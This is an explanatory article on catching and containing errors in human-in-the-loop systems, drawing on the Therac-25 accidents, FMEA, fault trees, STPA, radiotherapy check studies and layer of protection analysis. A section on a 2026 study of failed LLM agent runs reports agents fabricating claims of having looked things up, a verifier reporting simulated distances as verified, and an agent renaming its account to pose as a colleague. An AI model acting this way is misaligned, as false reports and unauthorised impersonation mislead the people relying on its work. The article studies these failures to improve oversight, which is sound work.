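# Error detection and containment in human-in-the-loop systems

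## What does it mean to catch and contain an error?

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews, approves or can stop what an automated component does. Pharmacists check prescriptions that software has drafted, plant operators supervise automatic controls, and programmers approve commands that an AI agent proposes. Engineers in process safety, nuclear power, medicine and transport have spent decades studying how such systems fail, and how to build them so that someone or something stops an error before it hurts anybody. The recurring difficulty is that the accuracy of the automated part, often the easiest thing to measure, does not measure how often the whole system causes harm. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, is among the best-documented examples.

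### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

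The basic danger came from combining an X-ray mode and an electron mode in one machine. X-ray mode needs a beam current about a hundred times stronger than electron mode, because a filter in the beam's path absorbs so much of it. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam comes on while the filter is out of the way, the patient gets a huge dose. The earlier Therac-20 guarded against this with mechanical interlocks, which physically keep a machine from running in an unsafe state, and with independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of that hardware on the Therac-25 and instead used software for much of the job, including checking that the turntable was in the right position.

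On March 21, 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to give a patient 180 rads of electrons. She typed "x" for X ray instead of "e" for electron, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and corrected it. The screen showed that the settings were "verified", then "beam ready", and she started the beam. After a moment the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The dose display showed 6 units out of the 202 she had requested, which looked like a large underdose, and the stop was classed as a low-priority "treatment pause". She pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause. Later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. The patient died five months later.

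The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and Leveson and Turner explain that the software could miss a correction the operator finished within that time. The screen showed electron mode and the turntable followed the correction, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The operator had caught and corrected her own mistake, but doing so quickly triggered the fault.

More care at the console would probably have achieved little. "Verified" meant only that the values set by hand in the treatment room matched the ones typed at the keyboard, not that the beam was safe. The manual did not explain Malfunction 54. The dose reading was too low because the overdose had saturated the ion chambers, the sensors that measure the beam. Someone had unplugged the video monitor, and the audio monitor was broken. Stops were also routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate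 malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, used the Therac-25 case in a 2026 opinion piece for C4ISRNET, a defence news site, to attack the reassurance that military AI will have a human in the loop. Dickerson says operators had restarted the machine so often that their confirmation no longer meant anything. That is probably the smaller part of the explanation, because even a perfectly vigilant operator would have been looking at a display that read 6 units. Leveson (2017) emphasises this lack of information in *The Therac-25*, arguing that a company cannot hand verification to operators without giving them some means of detecting errors.

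A second accident at Tyler three weeks later supports Leveson's reading. The same operator made the same edit on the same machine, but this time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise and her patient moaning, ran into the room and went straight to the hospital physicist. He took the machine out of service, but her patient had already received a fatal dose. The intercom may not fully explain her response, because she had also been through the first accident.

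### Prevention, detection, containment and recovery

People often speak of "catching" an error as if it were one job. The Therac-25 repairs show four.

Prevention keeps the error from happening. AECL's first remedy after Tyler was to have clinics pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open, so that nobody could make the edit that triggered the fault. Detection means that a person or mechanism notices the error. Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54, and after some practice he could type fast enough to do it at will. Containment limits how far an error's effects spread, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The final repair plan included a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level, whatever the software is doing. Recovery brings the patient or the system back to an acceptable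 state. This was not possible for the two Tyler patients, but a woman whom the machine had overdosed in Yakima, Washington, in 1985 was left with only minor disability and some scarring after surgery and skin grafts.

Detection and containment can happen separately. In the second Tyler accident, the operator detected the overdose within seconds, which protected later patients but not the man being treated. The opposite happened at a radiation therapy school in Chicago that taught students on a Therac-20. Ever since the school acquired the machine, fuses and breakers had tripped whenever a new class started. Frank Borger, the physicist there, eventually traced the trips to students' odd ways of editing the settings and to the same software bug that killed the Tyler patients. Each time, the Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so no patient was harmed even though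 nobody had known there was an error.

Other fields use slightly different categories. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish faults, errors and failures, and list fault prevention, tolerance, removal and forecasting as ways to deal with them. Patient-safety glossaries such as Hamad Medical Corporation's use "mitigating factor" for an action or circumstance that stops or moderates an incident's progress towards harm, a concept close to containment.

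### A hospital example, and the terms

The Therac-25 had one person at a console. Most arrangements have more people than that, so it helps to have a second example with several steps. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to draft medication orders. A physician approves each order, a pharmacist checks it, dispensing software enforces dose limits, and a nurse gives the drug. The basic terms look like this in that hospital:

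- *Error*: an action or output that departs from what was intended, or a plan that was wrong for its goal. The model drafts a daily order for a drug that the patient should take once a week.
- *Hazard*: a state of the system that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes. The physician has approved the daily order, and it is waiting in the pharmacy's queue.
- *Harm*: the injury or loss itself. The patient takes the drug every day and falls ill.
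- *Check*: a step at which a person or mechanism can notice an error. The pharmacist compares the order with the patient's record.
- *Miss*: an error that passes a check unnoticed. The pharmacist reads the daily order and lets it through.
- *False alarm*: a correct output that a check wrongly flags or stops. The pharmacist holds back an unusually high dose that this patient really does need.
- *Catch rate*: the share of the errors reaching a check that the check finds and corrects. A proofreader who corrects eight of the ten misspellings on a page has a catch rate of 80%.
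- *Statistical independence*: one check's missing an error does not change the chance that another check misses it too. The pharmacist and the nurse lose their independence if both rely on the same wrong body weight in the chart.

Not every error causes harm. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* defines an "adverse event" as an injury that results from medical care, and a "near miss" as a case that resolves by itself or that someone neutralises before the consequences develop. A hospital that counts only injuries therefore knows little about how many errors its staff stop, or how many are harmless only by luck.

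A check's catch rate is the share of the errors reaching it that it catches, so a rate measured on one mix of errors may not hold for another. If the physician removes all the obvious mistakes, the pharmacist sees only the subtle ones, and the pharmacist's catch rate may fall without any change in skill or effort. Catch rate also doesn't account for false alarms. A check that stopped every prescription would have a perfect catch rate, but waiting hours for a correct drug can harm a patient.

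### Who can catch an error

The person who made an error is often the first who could notice it, and knows what they intended. The Tyler operator saw within moments that she had typed the wrong letter. Self-checking works much less well when the plan itself was wrong, because the work then looks just as its author intended. In the hospital example, the author is a model, and if the same model checks its own draft, it may well repeat the misunderstanding.

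A reviewer judges someone else's work before it takes effect, as the physician does with the model's draft and the pharmacist does with the approved order. A later worker comes across the error while doing a different job. The nurse giving the drug is next to the patient, and may learn things that nobody reading the order on a screen knows, such as that the patient is much smaller than the dose implies or already took this medicine in the morning.

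An automated monitor compares what is happening with a rule or a limit. Dispensing software, for example, is not affected by fatigue, but it checks only what someone programmed it to check. If its limit applies only to single doses, it will pass a weekly drug mistakenly ordered daily, because each dose is within the limit.

Auditors look at records, usually after the event. When AECL sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) test results for its software repair, an FDA reviewer saw that the data showed the correction on the screen had no effect on the beam, the opposite of what the company meant to prove. The company's quality assurance manager checked and found that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The repair was working. Several people at AECL could have spotted the mistake before the company sent the form, but apparently none did.

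Sometimes the person affected is the one who detects the error. Leveson and Turner write that patients' reactions were the only real indication of how serious the Therac-25's problems were. The first known victim, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later AECL's engineers told him that it could not. The patient had detected the overdose correctly and at once, but this did not protect later patients, because nobody with the power to stop the machine believed it until there had been further accidents.

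### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of several checks in a row comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) described the defences of a high-technology system as layers, some engineered (such as alarms and automatic shutdowns), some relying on people, and some on procedures. Each layer is like a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Much of the model's value is that it shifted attention from the last person to touch the error to the weaknesses around that person.

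Safety professionals do not all interpret the Swiss cheese model the same way. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of them working in health care quality. Their answers matched Perneger's interpretation on about two thirds of the statements, where guessing would have matched half. When asked how to make the system safer, 76 chose plugging a hole and only 27 chose adding a slice. Only 14 agreed that a slice could be a procedure that alleviates an error's consequences. The respondents were volunteers and Perneger decided which answers were correct, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. But if the last result is roughly typical, many people who use the model associate it with preventing errors and overlook containment.

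The more serious weakness is that showing checks as separate slices can suggest that their holes are unrelated. Two checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a hundred if they failed independently, but still one in ten if they missed the same errors. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry in a US health agency's patient-safety glossary, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Labels on the X-ray film, a mark on the patient's skin and a last review in the operating room should prevent it, but haste in an emergency can defeat all three at once. The entry calls such shared failures distressingly common in health care.

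The Therac-25 had links of this kind too. The operator relied on the dose display, so her judgement and the display were hardly separate layers. In Yakima, confidence in the machine's safeguards weakened the staff's ability to recognise an overdose. AECL had modified the machine in September 1985 and told hospitals that the changes improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient there developed striped burns that December, the staff looked for other causes and X-rayed her heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not believed in an overdose because the manufacturer had installed the additional safety devices.

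Researchers also have broader criticisms of Reason's model. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) groups it with the domino model of the 1930s, as models that treat accidents as chains of events. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, defend the model against critics who find it simplistic and too general, citing its attention to the whole system and its sustained use in high-risk industries. Sustained use is a weak argument if its users disagree about what the model means. The model is good for explaining why one barrier is not enough, but it is a poor basis for calculating how much protection several barriers give.

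### From the model's accuracy to the patient

Even if the hospital knew exactly what share of the AI model's draft orders were correct, it could not tell from that alone how many patients the arrangement would harm.

Accuracy treats all errors alike, so a superfluous vitamin and a fatal overdose each count as one wrong order. It also leaves out what happens after the draft: whether the error looks wrong to a busy physician, whether the pharmacist relies on the same faulty record, whether the dose limit covers this kind of mistake, and whether the nurse has time to ask a question. The same software bug blew fuses on the Therac-20 and killed people on the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner concluded, "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used." The hospital needs to know its system-level reliability, the probability that the people, automation and safeguards together produce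 an acceptable outcome.

A model's error rate can fall while the number of errors that get past human reviewers rises. For example, a hospital's new model might make fewer mistakes overall but lead to more patient injuries, because it makes more of the plausible mistakes that a physician approves and a pharmacist passes.

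## How do designers find where an error can be stopped?

To find where someone could still stop a plausible mistake of that kind, the hospital has to trace an order from the model's draft to the patient. Safety engineers have several methods for this. Each starts from a different place, such as a step in the work, a harm or a command, so each tends to reveal weaknesses that the others miss. This section uses the example of the weekly drug that the model orders daily.

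### Going through the steps: process maps and FMEA

A process map charts the steps in a piece of work in order, with side branches for the smaller tasks within a step. The hospital's map would run from the model's draft through the physician, the pharmacist and the dispensing software to the nurse. *Comprehensive clinical implementation, workflow, and FMEA of bespoke silicone bolus*, which applies the method to custom-made radiotherapy accessories, recommends involving staff from every team and including enough detail to show the crucial steps, but not so much that the flow is hard to follow.

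Detail matters because a map entry such as "pharmacist checks order" gives little information about how good the check is. If the map also records what the pharmacist looks at, the hospital may discover that the pharmacist's screen shows a patient summary from the same model that drafted the order. If the map leaves out that link, designers won't find it with any later method.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team works through the map and lists the ways each step could fail. It rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe the result would be, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how likely it is to go undetected. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number. Rassiah, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, identified 50 possible failures in 27 steps of preparing a radiotherapy treatment, as the basis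 for a checklist. With invented ratings, three failures in the hospital might look like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly drug ordered daily | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Ten times the right single dose | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Unneeded vitamin | 2 | 7 | 4 | 56 |

Ordering a weekly drug daily and ordering a tenfold dose are equally severe and common errors in this example, but the dispensing software will stop only the tenfold dose. The daily order is within the software's limit and looks ordinary to people too. FMEA is useful because the team has to consider detection at every step, including dull ones that nobody would have suspected.

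However, using these scores to decide what to fix first can give absurd results. In the table, an unneeded vitamin scores slightly higher than a tenfold overdose because the ratings are rough ranks, and multiplication treats them as quantities. The detection rating is also often just a committee's opinion, and committees differ in which failures they identify. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) collected 579 high-risk failures from published analyses, of which about 317 were distinct. The most common, concerning the dose prescription, appeared only 25 times. Some of that variety is legitimate because clinics work differently.

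### Working backwards and forwards: fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

In FMEA, a team examines failures one at a time, so it can find every step tolerable and still overlook a dangerous combination. A fault tree is better for finding combinations. The analyst puts the harm at the top, asks what would have to happen to cause it, and repeats the question for each answer until the events need no further explanation. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

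Suppose the harm is that the patient takes the weekly drug every day. Below it, an AND gate joins four events that must all happen: the draft lists the drug as "daily", and the physician, the pharmacist and the nurse each miss the error. (The dispensing software is not among them because it limits only single doses.) The draft may be wrong because the model misread the chart or because the chart's medication list was already wrong. Each of the three people may miss the error through haste or because the draft matches the chart. The wrong medication list therefore sits under all four branches and could cause the harm by itself.

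In *Requirements and Risks II*, a set of lecture slides on systems with machine-learning components, Kang explains how to read such a tree using minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together guarantee the harm, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. One minimal cut set in the hospital's tree consists of the model's misreading and three separate human lapses. Another contains only the wrong list. Designers can then try to eliminate a cut set or add events to it. If the hospital programs the dispensing software to limit the weekly total as well as the single dose, every cut set gains an event, because the software must now fail too. Kang's example is a car's lane-keeping system, where adding an infrared sensor means that two sensors have to fail instead of one.

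A fault tree can also show who is supposed to catch each error. In *A standardized checklist is optimal for patients’ chart check*, the medical physicist Leonard Kim proposes linking each error in the tree to the check meant to stop it. The physicist's checklist is then the list of errors linked to the physicist's check. A hospital could write its pharmacists' checklist the same way, and any error without a link would be one that no check is meant to stop.

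The method covers only the harms and causes that somebody thought of, and Kang warns that a complete tree is generally impossible. A basic fault tree also shows little about timing. It places the nurse's check beside the physician's, but the patient may already have taken a tablet by the time the nurse could see that something is wrong.

An event tree runs in the other direction, from an error to its possible outcomes. It starts with the daily order and branches at each check, depending on whether the check catches the error. If the physician catches it, the correction takes a minute. If the pharmacist does, the drug may arrive late. If the nurse notices on the second day that the patient had a tablet the day before, the patient has had one correct dose and no harm. If all three miss it, the next chance to catch it may be a blood test, when the patient is already ill. Analysts can assign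 a probability to each branch to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but even without numbers, the tree shows which outcomes remain possible after each miss. Here it shows a long gap between the nurse's check and the blood test, which the hospital might fill by having a pharmacist visit the ward on the second day. Because each tree starts from a chosen error, the method doesn't help with errors that nobody has thought of.

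The bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at a hazard, here an approved daily order waiting in the pharmacy's queue. Lines connect the causes on the left to the hazard and the hazard to the consequences on the right, with the safeguards marked on the lines. On the left, the hospital might have an order form that offers only "once a week" for this drug, followed by the physician's review. On the right are the pharmacist, a limit on the weekly total, and perhaps a rule that the pharmacy sends the ward only one week's supply at a time. That supply is a single tablet, so even if everybody misses the error, the rule limits the harm until someone asks for more.

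A bow-tie diagram shows whether a system relies almost entirely on preventing the hazard and has little to limit the consequences. This is useful because, as Perneger's survey suggested, people who think in terms of layers of defence easily overlook containment. But barriers are easy to draw, and a box labelled "pharmacist review" looks as solid as an automatic limit. Deciding whether the review counts as a separate safeguard takes a stricter method, layer of protection analysis.

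### Looking for unsafe commands: STPA

Accidents can also happen when every part does what its designers specified, so an analyst who looks only for broken components can miss the cause. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. The engineers expected those signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software treated them as touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

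System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. Analysts first define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system. They then draw the control structure, which shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Finally, they work out scenarios in which those unsafe actions could occur.

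A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The pharmacist's power to put an order on hold illustrates them all:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The pharmacist does not hold the daily order for a weekly drug |
| Somebody takes it when it is dangerous | The pharmacist holds a correct order for an urgent antibiotic |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The hold starts after the nurse has collected the drug |
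| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The pharmacist lifts the hold before the physician has answered |

A team looking only for failures could easily leave out the second row, because the pharmacist did what a cautious checker is supposed to do. In STPA, a check is another source of commands, which can also hurt people.

The last row shows what the scenarios add. A pharmacist might lift a hold too soon because the screen displays "reviewed by physician". The message refers to the original approval, but the pharmacist takes it as the answer to the query. Everyone has followed the procedure, and the message is true. The word "verified" on the Therac-25's screen was misleading in much the same way. The remedy is better feedback, such as a message that shows which version of the order the physician reviewed and when.

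Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing, and a longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily more useful. They also argue that fault and event trees suit software and people badly, because neither fails at random the way a worn part does. This is a stronger objection to assigning probabilities to a tree than to drawing one. For example, the wrong medication list emerged from the hospital's fault tree without any numbers.

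Analysts using STPA assume the worst case, so they record an unsafe action even if an existing safeguard would probably stop its effects. This keeps them from explaining problems away, but the hospital can't use the basic method alone to decide which of fifty unsafe actions to fix first. It also needs at least a rough estimate of each action's severity and frequency.

### What makes a good containment point

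The methods produce a list of places where someone or something might intervene, but many will be poor choices. A good containment point has to pass four tests.

A check can stop an error only if the error is visible at that point. The nurse gives the same first tablet, at the same strength, whether the order is daily or weekly, and will notice nothing odd without reading the schedule and knowing the drug. Errors can also be hard for an expert to see, even one who is looking carefully. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, had software plan radiotherapy for 20 prostate patients from settings that a user types into a form. For five of the patients, they deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong safety margin around the treatment area, or both. Five physicists then reviewed the plans. They caught 80% of the wrong doses and never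 objected to a right one. Two of them made no comments on margins and so missed every margin error. The other three found all the wrong margins but also objected to many correct ones, and each passed between 13% and 63% of the correct cases.

This was a small experiment with reviewers from one institution. A wrong margin is harder to spot in the finished plan than on the form because the software plans the treatment around whatever margin it receives. If the margin is wrong, the plan still meets its dose targets, but for the wrong area. The margin is also hard to measure on a three-dimensional image, whereas on the form it is a number that the software can compare with the clinic's usual one. Court and colleagues are therefore adding default margins to the form, with a warning when a user changes them.

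A check must also happen while the error's effects can still be stopped. A radiotherapy department in New York used to review new patients' treatments at weekly meetings. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) reports that the problems found there rarely changed anyone's care, because treatment had already begun. In 2012 the department began a daily review before planning started, in which similar staff looked for similar problems while there was still time to act on them. Over time, the department found that 28% of cases needed some change.

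To stop an error, someone or something needs the time and authority to act. The first known Therac-25 victim had no authority over the machine. In the hospital, a pharmacist with twenty seconds per order has authority but little time, while a nurse may have time to ask a question but can't change the order if the physician doesn't answer. Software that can block an order has both the time and the authority to act.

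Finally, the cause of the error must not also make the check fail. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose ventilation system was supposed to clear smoke from the cabin if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction, the unit that powered the ventilation also shut down, so the valves could not move. The hospital's reviewers face a similar problem when the medication list is wrong, because they check the order against the same list that produced the mistake.

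These tests often conflict. An error tends to become more obvious as its consequences develop, but those consequences also make it harder to undo. A blood test may reveal the daily dosing beyond doubt, but only after the drug has harmed the patient. The best place to stop this error is probably the dispensing software, once it has a limit on the weekly total. At that point, the order states the frequency, the patient hasn't taken a dose, the software can block the order immediately, and the limit comes from a drug reference instead of the patient's chart. A containment measure that works without detection, such as sending one tablet at a time, doesn't need to pass the visibility test.

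### Which radiotherapy checks could catch an error?

The hospital could apply these tests to its real mistakes as well as to imagined ones. Ford and colleagues (2012) did this for radiotherapy in *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*. They took 4,407 incidents from 2007 to 2010 that staff at two academic clinics had voluntarily reported, none of which had harmed a patient. They graded the potential severity of each incident, then selected the 292 rated high and a random 30 rated low. For each selected incident, they asked which of 15 common quality checks could have detected it.

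On average, four of the 15 checks could have detected a high-severity incident, and 2.6 could have detected a low-severity one. A physicist's review of the treatment plan could have detected 63% of the incidents, and every other check less than half. Seven checks in combination could have detected 97%, and adding more did not raise the figure. The most effective combination included plan reviews by a physicist and a physician, a pause by the radiation therapists before treatment, and a measurement of the radiation that passes through the patient. Testing complex plans before treatment, a widely used and laborious check, added little.

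The choice of checks therefore matters more than their number, and a few errors get past all the standard ones. The 97% figure is the share of incidents that at least one check *could* have detected if the person doing it had looked in the right place and understood what they saw, not the share that checks actually caught. The incidents also include only errors that somebody noticed and reported, and the unnoticed errors may be exactly the ones that these checks cannot detect.

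Checks can miss many of the errors they could detect. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) later examined the physicist's plan review, the best single check in Ford's study. Of 356 potentially serious near misses that began before the review, the review caught or could have caught 180 (51%). Of those 180, 125 reached the review, and physicists caught 47 of these (38%). A check that could detect half of the errors reaching it and caught 38% of those would stop only about a fifth of the total.

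Two years later, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, planted errors in six mock treatment charts and asked eight physicists to review them. This time the physicists caught 67% of the errors. The rate may be higher partly because people who know they are in a study may look harder, and because staff may not bother to report errors they catch easily in daily work. The differences between types of error are more informative than the average. Reviewers caught a wrongly placed beam centre on a reference image 93% of the time, but none of them noticed a plan based on the wrong CT scan. Only a handful of reviews tested the CT scan error, so the true detection rate for it could be as high as 39%.

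Riegel and colleagues compared a committee's expectations with their department's records. Ten physicists reviewed 46 high-risk failures from a professional body's FMEA and marked the steps that sufficiently checked each one. They found five gaps, including poor communication about pacemakers, pregnancy and earlier radiation treatment. The incident reports showed that some of the "sufficient" checks were weak. The final plan check was supposed to be the main safeguard against incorrect beam settings, but it caught only 10 of 32 reported cases. The daily review before planning caught 61 of 83 wrong target doses. Because these are different kinds of error, the figures do not prove that earlier checks are generally better, but they suggest that a hospital should treat the detection ratings in its FMEA as guesses until it has compared them with what its staff actually catch.

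### Where AI agents' errors enter

Radiotherapy departments follow fixed steps, but an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and responds to the results, decides many of its steps as it runs. Designers therefore can't map every step in advance, but they can study the logs of failed runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* for 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. For each run, they recorded where the earliest error behind the failure entered, how it spread, whether anything in the log contradicted it, and which controls could have reached it.

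In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the error entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came after a median of another 67% of the run. In 37 of these runs, the error entered before the step that human labellers had earlier marked as decisive. Usually a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step acted on it. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original errors were bad decisions made despite adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as falsely claiming to have looked something up.

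Wang and colleagues also classified how the errors developed, and a run could fall into several categories:

- *Contamination*: the agents keep a wrong belief or plan and use it again. This occurred in 74 of the 95 runs.
- *Missing records*: nobody can properly diagnose the error because the log lacks information about what depended on what. This occurred in 44.
- *Cascade*: one error influences several later events. This occurred in 23.
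- *Effects outside the system*: restoring the agents to an earlier state would leave some of the consequences in place. This occurred in none.

The zero reflects the test environments, since in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The researchers' example of the last category comes from another published run, in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

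In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In one case, a verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

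The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Runs in which an agent noticed and repaired a mistake would mostly have succeeded and so been left out. Another language model, Claude, labelled the runs, and no human has yet checked a sample of its labels. However, in 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible, Claude placed the original error within one step of the step that human labellers had marked as decisive.

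The study's estimates of which controls would have helped are judgements based on the logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have helped in 74% of the failures, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, checking beliefs against the outside world before acting on them in 43%, and human review in 33%, though human review was never the most direct control. A person who sees only an agent's final answer may have no sign that it rests on a fact the agent invented at the start of the run, so a reviewer probably needs to see where the important claims came from.

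Some failures came from outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter crashed the agent in charge, and in 25 of them the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those cases, the error had already been labeled as a different agent's fault. A process map that showed only the agents could not have shown where this error occurred.

### Why early errors are harder to contain

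An error is easy to remove before later steps rely on it. After that, deleting the original leaves copies that also have to be found. In the agent study, the typical error passed through five recorded stages before the failure, often from one agent's beliefs into a message and then into another agent's actions.

Reuse also weakens later checks. If a false fact has entered the plan, the next agent may check its work against the plan and find no conflict. The longer the error has been there, the more sound work the system has to discard with it.

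Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much early recovery matters. A run is either clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, only about 11% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% avoid failure. The share rises because a contaminated run is then five times as likely to recover as to fail at any given step, so it recovers five times out of six.

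The percentages are invented, and the model keeps the chance of recovery constant. If reuse makes an error harder to remove, that chance falls over time, so a check soon after the error enters is more useful than the same check later.

Restoring a saved state is often not enough either. By the study's estimate, returning the agents to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it. The hospital's wrong medication list creates the same problem. If the pharmacist corrects the daily order but nobody corrects the list, the model will probably draft the same order at the patient's next admission, and the family doctor may already have a letter that repeats the mistake.

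## When does a person's check count as a layer of protection?

On the hospital's map, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse stand between the model's wrong draft and the patient. They could amount to three safeguards, one or none, depending on what they look at, how much time they have and what they can do when something seems wrong. Chemical engineers face the same question about plant operators. Since the 1990s they have answered it with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which an operator's response counts as a layer only if the plant can show that it would work.

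### How the calculation works

An analyst using LOPA considers one cause and one consequence at a time, and estimates how many times a year the cause, called the *initiating event*, happens. The analyst then identifies the *independent protection layers*, the safeguards that work regardless of what caused the event or whether other safeguards fail. Each layer has a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. Multiplying the event's frequency by these probabilities gives the expected frequency of the harm. The analyst compares this with a *target frequency*, the most the company will accept for harm of that kind. If the expected frequency is above the target, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

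Suppose a fuel tank starts to overfill once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm sounds, and the operator who should stop the flow fails to do so 1 time in 10. An automatic trip, which closes the inlet valve by itself, fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of overflows is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one in 10,000 years. If the target is also 0.0001, the plant just meets it.

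Now suppose the tank is overfilling because the same operator sent fuel to the wrong tank. The operator no longer counts as a layer, and the result is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. The plant has the same people and equipment as before, but it misses its target by a factor of ten.

An operator who made the initial mistake gets no credit as an independent protection layer (IPL) for responding to the alarm, because whatever led to the mistake, such as fatigue, distraction or a faulty instruction, may well still be present when the alarm sounds (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026, *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*). This is harsh, since people do correct their own mistakes, as the Therac-25 operator in Tyler did within moments.

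European guidance is slightly less strict. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends the same simple rule but lets a specialist in human reliability make a case for some credit. *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), from INERIS, a French institute for industrial risk, goes further by accepting a check by the same person if the check belongs to a separate piece of work. Neither body counts noticing your own slip during the task as a layer, because that ability already affects how often you make mistakes.

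### What a human response has to satisfy

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, publishes the guidelines that many LOPA analysts use. Drawing on them, Bridges and colleagues set these conditions for counting a person's response to an alarm or a bad reading:

- *Independence*: no single failure can disable both this response and another layer, and whatever caused the event cannot also disable the response.
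- *Capability*: the person can actually do the job. The instructions cover the situation, the tools are there, and the operator is strong enough to turn the valve.
- *Time*: the person can notice the problem, decide what to do and finish doing it before it is too late.
- *Practice*: everyone who might be on duty has trained for this response, including the people who cover for illness and holidays.
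- *Validation*: the site has evidence that its staff succeed as often as the analysis assumes.
- *Audit*: someone regularly checks that the training and testing still happen, typically after one year and then every five.

Bridges and colleagues are consultants who think companies are too reluctant to rely on people, so their conditions are worth checking against those of public bodies. HSE requires every layer to be effective, independent and auditable, and describes this as consistent with the CCPS's approach. INERIS starts with independence, effectiveness and response time, and gives no credit to a response that fails any of these. There is little disagreement about the conditions, but the numerical credit given to a person who meets them is more doubtful.

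### Where the figure of 1 in 10 comes from

Bridges and colleagues let a site assume that a person fails 1 time in 10, with no further calculation, if the answer to all four of these questions is no:

1. Does the operator have less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act?
2. Must the operator respond without explicit criteria and instructions?
3. Does the response involve several people?
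4. Does the operator get no feedback on whether the action is working?

A single yes means that the site has to calculate the failure rate or measure it.

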